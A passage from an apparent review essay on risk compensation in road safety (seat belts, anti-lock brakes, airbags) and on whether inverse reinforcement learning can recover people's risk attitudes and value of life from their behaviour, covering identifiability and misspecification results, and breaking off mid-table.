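Other researchers soon challenged Peltzman's result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable for prediction. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated his model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offsetting behaviour. Crandall and Graham (1984) did find some in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, but the engineering benefits were much larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, judged the offset important but could not estimate it precisely.

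Much of this work relied on national totals, which make it hard to separate the effect of seat belts from changes in roads, incomes and much else over the same period. American states provide a better comparison because they adopted seat-belt laws at different times from late 1984 onwards. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use and deaths from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983–1997.

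In a simple comparison, higher belt use was associated with more deaths per mile, both inside and outside cars. This could reflect risk compensation, but it could also arise because people have more reason to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time, and used only the changes in belt use that resulted from new laws. Use rose by about 22 percentage points where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, and by 11 where police could fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for another offence.

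Cohen and Einav estimated that each extra percentage point of seat belt use saved about 136 people in cars a year. They found no statistically significant change in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The version of their analysis that produced the 136 figure implies about 18 more deaths a year in this group, with a standard error also of about 18, while another version implies slightly fewer deaths. Extra deaths in this group could therefore have offset some of the lives saved in cars, but are unlikely to have offset all of them.

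The laws still saved fewer people than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500–3,000 lives a year, compared with an official figure of 5,536. Riskier driving could explain part of the shortfall, but so could an official estimate that was too high.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and a newer method that allows a law's effect to differ between states and over time. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the replication as successful. Laws that let police stop drivers for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

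Studies of individual drivers are less consistent. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites an experiment in which people who did not normally wear seat belts drove faster and closer to the car in front when they had to wear one. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) reviews other field studies and a test-track experiment that found no such change. People who don't usually wear belts may well change their driving more than most, but if so, the added risk did not cancel the benefit of seat-belt laws.

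### Anti-lock brakes and airbags

Anti-lock brakes, unlike seat belts, change how a car handles. They stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard and can usually stop sooner on a wet road. Using past crash data, a German researcher predicted that fitting them to every car in the country would reduce severe crashes by 10–15%.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial that tested this with Munich taxis in real traffic. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data in 1981–1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985–1986. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, but the total number was no different. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated,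 including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions.

People often cite the trial in support of Wilde, but Science Serving Society notes that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. The brakes therefore reduced harm in a way that a count of crashes would not show, though by less than engineers expected.

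A later Norwegian study, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), had a similar result. It used video recordings of 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely but drove no faster, perhaps because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their speed. The brakes were not assigned at random, so the drivers who had them may have differed from the others in other ways.

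American evidence gives less support to risk compensation. Early data showed that cars with anti-lock brakes had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Faster driving could explain the increase. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, tested this by measuring speeds from bridges over four Ohio highways and using licence plates to identify each car's brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. Another NHTSA study, using instrumented cars, also found that drivers with anti-lock brakes did not go faster or brake harder.

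Mazzae and colleagues' conclusion that drivers do not adapt to anti-lock brakes in ordinary traffic is too broad. The roadside study measured only speed on divided highways in daylight, and taxi drivers in Oslo had adapted by following more closely. Drivers' ignorance about their brakes may explain much of the difference between the studies. In an American telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. On a test track, drivers with the brakes went faster only if they had practised braking hard, and taxi drivers get plenty of practice because they brake all day.

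Airbags are a useful contrast because they reduce injuries without preventing crashes. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes during that time. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy both, so a simple comparison would mistake the effect of their caution for an effect of the equipment. To correct for this, the analysis used insurance discounts and drivers' previous cars, which affect the choice of equipment but shouldn't otherwise affect accidents.

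Winston and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips. Their data cannot establish this, because they did not measure speed and their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. For airbags, they estimated a 20% fall in the chance of such an accident, with a standard error of 25%. Federal engineers had predicted a 20% fall in injuries if people drove as before, so the estimate is as consistent with drivers taking no extra risk as with their cancelling out the whole benefit.

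### Which safety measures people offset

A simple formula makes it easier to compare measures of different kinds:

actual gain in safety = (1 + f) × expected gain

Here f describes how people respond. It is 0 if they behave as before, −1 if they cancel the whole gain, and below −1 if they end up less safe. In the speed model, halving the car's danger gives an f of about −0.74 for a driver who wants to save time. The table lists examples from Science Serving Society's review.

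| Change | What happened | f |
|---|---|---|
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Cars hit about twice as many people, relative to the number crossing, as at unmarked ones | Below −1 |
| Faster acceleration | Drivers pulled out into gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, using most of the 0.50 seconds they had gained | −0.74 |
| Studded winter tyres | Drivers took a bend faster but kept a larger safety margin | Between −1 and 0 |
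| Protective beams inside car doors | Most drivers did not know about them | Close to 0 |

Motor racing is an example of a large offset. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Racing drivers know their cars very well and have an unusually strong reason to go faster.

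Offsets therefore seem to be largest when people notice a change and can use it to get something they want, and small or absent when they don't know about it or gain little by responding. Seat belts don't fit this pattern neatly, because everyone notices them and the laws still produced little sign of riskier driving. In the speed model, halving the chance of a fatal crash has the same effect on speed as halving the loss from one. Real drivers, however, seem to respond more to equipment that changes how the car handles than to equipment that protects them in a crash they don't expect to have. This may be partly rational, since a belt doesn't prevent a wrecked car or an injured pedestrian. But it probably also reflects how drivers perceive danger, and an observer who ignored this would misread their preferences.

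### A new device as a natural experiment

Risk compensation makes accident rates hard to interpret, but it can help reveal the trade-off behind them. A new safety device, like a change in speed limits, can act as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances much as a deliberate trial would. Researchers can then see how the same people behave when the risks or benefits of their choices change.

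In the speed model, the response to a safer car shows why people drive fast. If speed rises by 15% when k halves, saving time is a likely motive, while a rise of 26% would suggest that drivers enjoy the speed itself. The percentage does not depend on c or L, so it cannot show how much drivers value their lives. For that, an observer needs to know how fast they drive in a car whose danger is known. For a driver who wants only to save time, the first equation rearranges to

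L ÷ c = 1 ÷ (4 × risk of death per hour)

At 60 mph and the US average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, the risk is about 1 in 1.5 million per hour. The driver is therefore trading about 379,000 hours per death, or $8.3 million at the federal value of time used earlier. An observer could have calculated the same number from a single speed record, but only by assuming the driver's motive. The driver's response to the new device provides evidence for or against that assumption, and responses to several devices that changed the danger by different amounts would provide more.

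The experiment works only if the observer knows what drivers believe about the device. Suppose new brakes halve the danger, but drivers think they cut it by three quarters. Drivers who want to save time would go 32% faster, and their risk per mile would rise by 52%. An observer who assumed they understood the brakes would conclude that they loved speed or had stopped caring about death. The Munich drivers who overestimated their brakes show that people do misjudge safety devices. Similar mistakes may explain what happened at the painted crossings, where pedestrians seem to have relied on the paint more than approaching drivers' behaviour justified.

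Who gets the device also matters, because cautious people may be the first to buy it, as in Washington State. Requiring the device by law or assigning it at random largely avoids this problem. Researchers also need to observe drivers for long enough, because someone with a new car may take months to discover what it can do.

### When a system acts on what it has learned

An AI system that watches traffic has to account for changes in technology. If it also makes decisions about roads, it has to account for those decisions too, because they change how dangerous the roads are and therefore the behaviour it learns from.

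Suppose such a system infers the value of a statistical life from traffic speeds and uses it to decide which crash barriers to build. Its first estimate is $8.3 million. Then safer cars halve k, and drivers speed up by 15%. If the system still uses the old k, it will calculate that the value of a statistical life has halved to about $4.1 million. It will then reject a barrier that would save lives at $6 million each, although drivers value their lives as much as before.

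Without the barriers, the roads become more dangerous and people slow down. The system then infers that they value life more highly and starts approving barriers again. Its estimates would change with its own decisions about barriers, and collecting more data in the same way would not correct them.

A system that treated the accident rate as the public's tolerance would make a different mistake. Imagine a road with 10 deaths a year. The system halves the danger and predicts 5 deaths, but drivers speed up and there are 8.7, or more if the faster road attracts extra traffic. Because the system takes 10 as the number the public accepts, it could treat the safety spending as excessive and let the road deteriorate until deaths returned to 10.

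To avoid both errors, the system has to keep its estimate of what drivers want separate from its record of what they do. If it had learned the ratio of L to c and knew the new danger, it could have predicted 8.7 deaths before anyone rebuilt the road. Economists had the same advantage when they predicted how Danish car owners would respond to untried taxes. But the prediction also depends on how drivers will perceive the change, which old records may not show.

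Driver assistance makes this harder, because the system that learns from the driver may also do part of the driving. Suppose a car learns from human driving how much distance people like to keep, and then begins to brake for them. Those drivers were watching the road when they kept that distance, because they knew nobody else would brake. Some of the Munich drivers became less attentive after getting only better brakes, and a driver whose car brakes by itself has even less reason to pay attention.

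## Can risk attitudes be recovered from behaviour if people choose well?

Many of the difficulties so far arise because people misjudge dangers or contradict themselves. Suppose instead that people know the odds and always choose the option they prefer, or are at least more likely to choose an option the more they prefer it. An AI system that observed them for long enough could predict their choices in familiar conditions. It could still be wrong about the reasons for those choices, and therefore about what people would do if the danger changed.

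### One choice, many rewards

In their 2000 paper, Ng and Russell assumed that the person always acts optimally, and acknowledged that many reward functions would still fit the same behaviour. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal because no action is better than another.

Ruling out that reward still leaves many others. Suppose a driver can make a trip at three speeds. Compared with driving slowly, the medium speed saves 3 minutes and adds 1 in 10 million to the chance of death, while the fast speed saves 5 minutes and adds 2 in 10 million. The driver always chooses medium. If only time and survival matter, the driver must value avoiding a statistical death at less than 30 million minutes, or they would choose the slow speed. They must also value it at more than 20 million minutes, because they won't add another 1 in 10 million to the risk to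 save 2 more minutes. At the federal value of time used earlier, the range is about $7.3 million to $10.9 million.

Every rate in that range produces the same driving. The rates differ only in the ranking of options this driver never chooses. The second choice would be fast below 25 million minutes and slow above it.

Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. With the value of a minute held fixed, this rule gives 25 million for the driver. But the rule only selects an answer, and watching the driver for another ten years would not test that answer. According to Rawat and Rust, later work showed that using the rule amounts to assuming in advance that people care about few things.

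Less consistent drivers reveal more. Under logit choice, the ratio of two choice probabilities depends on the difference in value between the options:

ln(P(a) ÷ P(b)) = β × (Q(a) − Q(b))

Suppose the driver goes at medium speed on 50% of trips, slowly on 30% and fast on 20%. Let m be the value of a minute and D the cost of an extra 1 in 10 million chance of death. Then

medium against slow: 3m − D = ln(50/30) ÷ β = 0.51 ÷ β

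medium against fast: D − 2m = ln(50/20) ÷ β = 0.92 ÷ β

Solving the two equations gives D/m = 2.64, or 26.4 million minutes per death, and β cancels out. The driver's lapses narrow a range to a single number, but only because the calculation assumes that nothing besides time and survival matters.

### The same equations in economics

The economists' version of the method, called dynamic discrete choice, dates from the 1980s and puts erratic behaviour down to some extra appeal of each option that the observer cannot see. One common form of inverse reinforcement learning, based on maximum entropy, instead gives the person a bonus for keeping their behaviour varied. Rawat and Rust show that, under standard assumptions about the hidden appeal, both lead to the same pair of equations:

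Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. V is the value of being in a state, given how the person will choose from then on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on what happens one step later. The logit formula then turns Q into choice probabilities.

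The equations are the same, so working backwards from probabilities to rewards is just as difficult. If there are 100 road situations with three available speeds in each, 300 rewards must be inferred from only 200 independent probabilities, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to one.

A particularly unhelpful solution always exists. Set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, divided by β:

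r(s, a) = (1/β) × ln P(a | s)

Putting this into the second equation makes V zero in every state, so the future-value term disappears and the model reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly. If β is 1 and drivers speed 73% of the time, the reward is −0.31 for speeding and −1.31 for holding steady. But these rewards are no better than imitation learning for predicting how drivers would respond to a change in policing.

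Economists usually get around this problem by adding assumptions. They may assume that the reward has only a few components, as in the three-speed example, or that the reward for one action in each state is already known. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong value for that known reward can fit the data perfectly and still give wrong predictions. Assuming a value is most believable where people can simply leave. Someone who stops reading a serialised novel gets nothing more from it, so an analyst can set the reward for stopping to zero. Driving offers no such option, because a driver who pulls over still needs to reach a destination.

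A further assumption is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which also causes problems in wage studies. Analysts can drop this assumption if they already know the reward. In professional tennis, for instance, they can assume that servers want to win the game and infer what servers believe about their chances. Analysts can't do this when they are trying to learn how much someone values safety, because the reward is what they don't know.

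### What stays hidden

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which rewards remain indistinguishable, even with unlimited data, for optimal behaviour and for two versions of logit choice. In the first version, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses noisily now but plans as if all their later choices will be perfect. In the second, a maximum-entropy person also allows for the variety in their later choices, so they might prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections they could miss.

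For both versions of logit choice, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, next-state redistribution, or a combination of the two. Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later in time. If γ is 0.9, a penalty of 10 for an illness one step from now has the same effect as a penalty of 9 for the exposure that leads to it. Next-state redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Redistribution matters most for risk, as the table shows with three possible rewards, measured in minutes, for driving fast instead of holding steady.

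| What the driver cares about | Reward on every fast trip | Extra reward in a crash | Average if 1 fast trip in a million ends in a crash | Average if 4 in a million do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time and avoiding crashes | +3 | −2,000,000 | +1 | −5 |
| Saving time and avoiding the act of speeding | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Crashing, with a dislike of speeding | −1 | +2,000,000 | +1 | +7 |

All three drivers behave identically on the ordinary road. On an icy road that is four times as dangerous, the driver who wants to avoid crashes slows down, while the one who dislikes speeding drives as before. Common sense rules out the bottom row, but either of the other two could describe a real driver. Many American drivers told Steinbach and colleagues that they held back for fear of a ticket, which is a penalty for speeding itself.

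Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine uses the reward in the environment where it was learned, because all the rewards that fit logit behaviour rank every possible way of behaving there in the same order. Optimal behaviour reveals less because it identifies the best way to behave but, outside trivial cases, not the order of the rest. This is why we couldn't tell which option the driver who always chose medium would rank second.

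The guarantee does not hold in a new environment. If the probabilities of what follows an action differ at all, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows. The same happens if the discount factor differs, except where actions have no effect on what happens next. A tiny change can matter this much because nothing limits the size of a redistribution. For example, a reward of 2 billion for a crash, offset by a penalty of 1,999 on every fast trip, also averages +1 on the ordinary road. If crashes became 1% more common, the average would rise to +21.

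These are worst cases over every conceivable reward function, most of which nobody would seriously propose. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model fitted to a field experiment's control group accurately predicted how others would respond to a change. They also note that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour. But they give the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward function in a city, confuses what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, and then fails on rural roads.

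A learning method can be designed to separate the reward an agent pursues from the effects of its surroundings, so that the reward still applies when the surroundings change. In a simulation that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers disabled two of a four-legged robot's legs. The robot failed completely if it had learned to copy movements, but developed a new, crawling gait if it had learned with this kind of method. However, the proof that the method finds the right reward assumes a world without chance, so it does not apply to questions about risk.

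Observing the same people in two sufficiently different environments helps more, because it can identify their rewards up to a constant, according to another result in the survey. For the drivers in the table, records from both the ordinary and the icy road would be enough to tell a fear of crashes from a dislike of speeding. Introducing a new safety device could also distinguish the two, provided that people understood what it did.

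### Caution or a high cost of harm?

The rewards discussed so far assume that people care only about average outcomes, which economists call risk neutrality. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes the same. Under this assumption, a cautious person looks like someone who considers the harm very bad.

Suppose a driver can take a direct road with a 1% chance of a minor collision, or a safe detour. The driver takes the detour if it adds less than 10 minutes and the direct road otherwise. A risk-neutral driver would behave like this if a collision were as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, since 1% of 1,000 is 10.

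A risk-averse driver with a much lower cost would do the same. Say that the driver weighs each loss by its square, so that losing 100 minutes is a hundred times as bad as losing 10. If a collision costs C minutes and happens with probability p, the longest acceptable detour t satisfies

t² = p × C²

With p at 1% and t at 10 minutes, C is only 100. However many trips we observed on these two roads, they would fit both drivers equally well.

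Another kind of cautious driver judges a road by its conditional value at risk, which here is the average loss over the worst tenth of possible trips. On the direct road, that tenth consists of the 1% of trips that end in a collision and another 9% that don't. If a collision counts as a loss of 100 minutes, the average is again 10 minutes. The table gives the longest detour that each driver would take as the danger grows.

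| Chance of a collision | Risk neutral, collision costs 1,000 | Squares losses, collision costs 100 | Averages the worst tenth, collision costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4% | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 25% | 250 minutes | 50 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 100% | 1,000 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |

If we observe choices at different levels of danger, we can soon distinguish the driver who squares losses from the risk-neutral driver. But the driver who averages the worst tenth of outcomes behaves like the risk-neutral driver whenever the chance of a collision is 10% or less. Almost all everyday risks of death are far smaller than that, so records of everyday choices could not distinguish these two drivers, however much the risks varied.

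For many purposes this wouldn't matter, because both drivers would pay the same for a small improvement in safety and so have the same value of a statistical life. The mistake would matter if a machine learned from watching someone avoid small dangers and then advised them on a large one, such as an operation with a 20% chance of serious harm. It could overstate how bad they considered that harm.

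### Learning how people weigh bad outcomes

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, tried to learn the attitude to risk along with the costs. Extending earlier work by Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues, they assumed that people judge uncertain costs with a coherent risk measure. This is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number and meets four conditions:

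- If one prospect never costs more than another, it does not count as riskier.
- Adding a certain cost raises the number by exactly that cost.
- Doubling every cost doubles the number.
- Two uncertain costs taken together are no riskier than the sum of the two taken separately, so spreading risk never hurts.

The average cost meets these conditions, and so does conditional value at risk. Every such rule is equivalent to keeping a set of possible probabilities and using whichever makes the average cost highest:

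risk = max over q in the set of (q₁ × cost 1 + q₂ × cost 2 + …)

If the set contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk neutral. If it contains all possible probabilities, the person considers only the worst case.

This avoids the absurdity that Rabin found in the standard theory of risk aversion. Suppose Dana treats a 50% chance of losing as if it were 55%. She would refuse to risk $100 to win $110, but would risk $1,000 to win $1,500. The drawback is that doubling the stakes can never change her attitude, although experiments suggest that it does for real people.

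A set of probabilities can also describe people who don't know the odds. In a problem posed by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins. No single belief about the second urn explains this, but someone who assumes the worst mixture for each bet would choose this way.

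To test the method, Singh and colleagues had ten people drive in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each followed an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car accelerated, braked or did nothing, each with a probability of 30%, or changed lanes with a probability of 10%. The drivers knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. Each driver practised for a minute. The program was then trained on one minute of driving and tested on its predictions of the next.

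Allowing for risk attitudes reduced the error in the predicted distance between the cars for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22%. The error fell most for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. The program inferred that this driver acted as if the probability of braking were roughly 50–85%. The error fell least for a driver who followed at about three car lengths and seemed close to risk neutral.

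The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether a risk-neutral model accounts for caution by assigning a higher cost to harm. Singh and colleagues report the inferred costs for two cautious drivers. For one, the risk-neutral model put about 2.5 times as much weight on getting too close to the leading car as the risk-sensitive model did. For the other, who stayed six lengths back, it put half as much. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the costs cannot make up for a missing risk attitude, and the risk-sensitive model's better predictions support this. But the experiment tested ten people in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, so it provides little evidence of how much real danger anyone would accept.

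The result also doesn't separate caution from belief, a problem it shares with wage studies. A driver who thought the leading car braked 60% of the time would follow at the same distance as one who knew the true figure and gave it double weight. Covering both cases with one model is a drawback for measuring risk tolerance, although Singh and colleagues count it as an advantage.

Another difficulty is that the calculation multiplies the cost of an outcome by the weight on its probability, so different combinations can give the same answer. In the detour example, 1% × 1,000 and 10% × 100 both give 10. Singh and colleagues can often separate the two because their costs, such as being too far from the leading car, arise to some degree whatever that car does. The cost of death is harder to separate from its weight because death occurs only in the worst outcome, so there is nothing to compare it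 with.

### Losses, gains and a learned utility

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, started from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In its usual form, the value of an outcome y is

k₊ × (y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains, and −k₋ × (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses

The reference point is y₀. When k₋ is larger than k₊, losses count for more than gains of the same size. When the exponents ζ₊ and ζ₋ are below 1, as experiments usually suggest, people avoid risk when facing gains and seek it when facing losses. The program adjusts these numbers until the model's behaviour matches the person's.

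Suppose both exponents are 0.5 and the reference point is arriving on time. Being 10 minutes late for certain feels worse than an even chance of being 20 minutes late or on time, because √10 is 3.2 and half of √20 is 2.2. By the same arithmetic, being 10 minutes early for certain feels better than an even chance of being 20 minutes early or on time. An observer who didn't know when the driver was due would see a driver who was cautious on some days and reckless on others, for no visible reason.

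Singh and colleagues object that this approach requires researchers to choose the form of the value function in advance, which is difficult for a new problem. But a value function is easier to interpret than a set of probabilities and, unlike a coherent risk measure, can represent someone who sometimes seeks risk.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, keep the task and the attitude to risk apart. A reward function r describes what the person is trying to do, and a utility function U describes how much they value each possible total. The person maximises

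average of U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

where H is the number of steps. If U is a straight line, the person is risk neutral. If it flattens out as the total rises, they are risk averse. In a world without chance, the shape of U makes no difference, so even a perfect record of choices between certain outcomes reveals nothing about it.

Learning the reward and utility functions together is the hardest and most interesting version of the problem. Lazzati and Metelli study an easier version, in which the observer already knows the reward. They show that even then, behaviour doesn't determine the utility function. Suppose someone takes a certain €50 over an even chance of €150. On a scale where €0 has a utility of 0 and €150 a utility of 1, this shows only that €50 has a utility above 0.5. A person for whom that utility is 0.55 and one for whom it is 0.7 would both make this choice, but if the chance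 of €150 rose to 60%, the first would gamble and the second would not.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a utility which fits a person's past behaviour can therefore fail to predict what they do when the probabilities or the rewards change. Records from several environments reduce this problem, as they do when inferring rewards. In this example, each new set of odds would narrow the range of possible utilities for €50. For a society's tacit risk tolerance, however, the observer starts without knowing either the utility or the rewards.

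### Why an ordinary reward is not enough

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a person's caution generally cannot be built into the reward function itself. Their result applies to rewards that are scalar, meaning that each is a single number, and Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the present state and action.

An example adapted from Lazzati and Metelli shows why. Someone whose utility is the square root of their total winnings chooses between a certain €50 and a 50% chance of €150.

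| Winnings so far | Utility if they take €50 | Average utility if they gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 7.07 | 6.12 | Take €50 |
| €1,000 | 32.40 | 32.77 | Gamble |

The options are the same in both rows, and only the past differs. A reward that depends only on the present would favour the same option each time. The certain €50 adds 7.07 to the utility of someone with nothing but only 0.78 to that of someone with €1,000, so no fixed reward for taking it can be right for both.

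Skalse and Abate's theorem generalises this. If two reward functions rank all possible histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the total reward under one must be a straight-line function of the total under the other. A risk-averse utility is a curved function of total reward, so ordinary rewards cannot express any of the standard ones (exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic).

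Regulators often bring expected harm below a threshold first and only then pursue other aims. The same paper shows that, outside trivial cases, ordinary rewards cannot express this kind of safety limit, because they have to trade harm against other aims at a constant rate.

These results set a demanding standard, because the reward must correctly rank every way of behaving, not just identify the best. If the best way of behaving is a fixed rule that depends only on the present state, some ordinary reward will always make it optimal. The results also have exceptions where each state can be reached by only one path, since the state then reveals the whole past. But a reward designed for one such environment would not produce the same attitude to risk in another.

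A more general solution is to add the running total to the description of the state. A government that wants to avoid any year with more than 100 road deaths should be far stricter in November after 99 deaths than after 40. A program could explain this difference if its data included the running total, but not from the day's traffic alone. Lazzati and Metelli use this method to calculate what a risk-averse person would do. They warn that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

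The observer also has to know which total the person cares about. The driver who squared losses counted only the minutes added to the normal journey. If the driver instead squared the length of the whole journey, and the direct road normally took an hour, the same willingness to make a 10-minute detour would imply that a collision was as bad as a delay of about 306 minutes, not 100.

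## Can risk attitudes be recovered if people make mistakes?

If people choose well, observing them in several environments removes much of the doubt about what they care about. This can fail if they make mistakes of an unknown kind. A driver who speeds in dry weather, in rain and on ice may care little about dying, or may care a great deal but underestimate the danger every time.

### Planners and rewards

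Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's reasoning, habits and biases:

behaviour = p(R)

The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. The table shows three extreme explanations of the same driver's behaviour.

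| Planner | Reward | Picture of the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver actually does, 0 for anything else | Rational, and wants to do exactly this |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver actually does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do anything else, and fails every time |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts by reflex |

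All three predict the same actions on every road, in every car and in any weather, so further observation can't tell them apart. A machine that acted on one of these rewards would be taking a large risk, because whatever it did, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the observed behaviour.

Less absurd explanations can conflict just as sharply. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game instead of folding. The odds favour her, but Bob's confidence suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Alice may call because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she trusts her reading of Bob's mood and wants to flatter him by letting him win. These rewards are exact opposites, and Alice is rational under both. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help only if the observer assumes that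 she then does what she wants.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each explanation in the table copies the behaviour and adds a line or two, so it is hardly longer than that description.

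A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to quantify every such bias. Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't rule out one in which the person wants the opposite and always plans badly, since reversing both the preferences and the planning adds almost nothing to the program's length.

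Parts of this argument are less certain than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, rather than prove, that sensible explanations are more complex. They support this with examples and by noting that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for separating preferences from errors.

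They propose adding normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, because observation alone can't supply these. People must already share many such assumptions, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree. Some are easy to accept, such as that people usually prefer to stay alive and usually act in ways that serve their aims. Under these two assumptions, all three explanations in the table look wrong, so the theorem is no reason to doubt that most drivers want to survive.

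Measuring how much drivers want to survive requires further assumptions, some of them contestable. Most people would call a driver's false belief about the odds a mistake, so an analyst could reasonably correct for it if there were evidence of what the driver believed.

Other cases divide people. The economist Maurice Allais devised a problem with two parts:

- Choose $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
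- Choose an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first part and the chance of $5 million in the second. This combination violates standard theory, because the second part is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine that learns risk attitudes should correct for the attraction of certainty if it is a mistake and respect it if it is a preference, but people's choices are the same in either case.

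### How wrong a behavioural model can be

Even an analyst who has settled what counts as a mistake needs a model of behaviour, and any practical model will be wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences turn into actions would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. The analyst therefore needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

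In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate, assuming unlimited data. A learned reward might identify the best way of behaving, or it might rank every way of behaving correctly, which is a stricter test.

| Assumed model | When it still identifies the best behaviour | When it still ranks all behaviour correctly |
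|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if the model is exactly right | Never guaranteed, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the best action is always the most common one | If only the level of noise is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | If only the level of noise is wrong |

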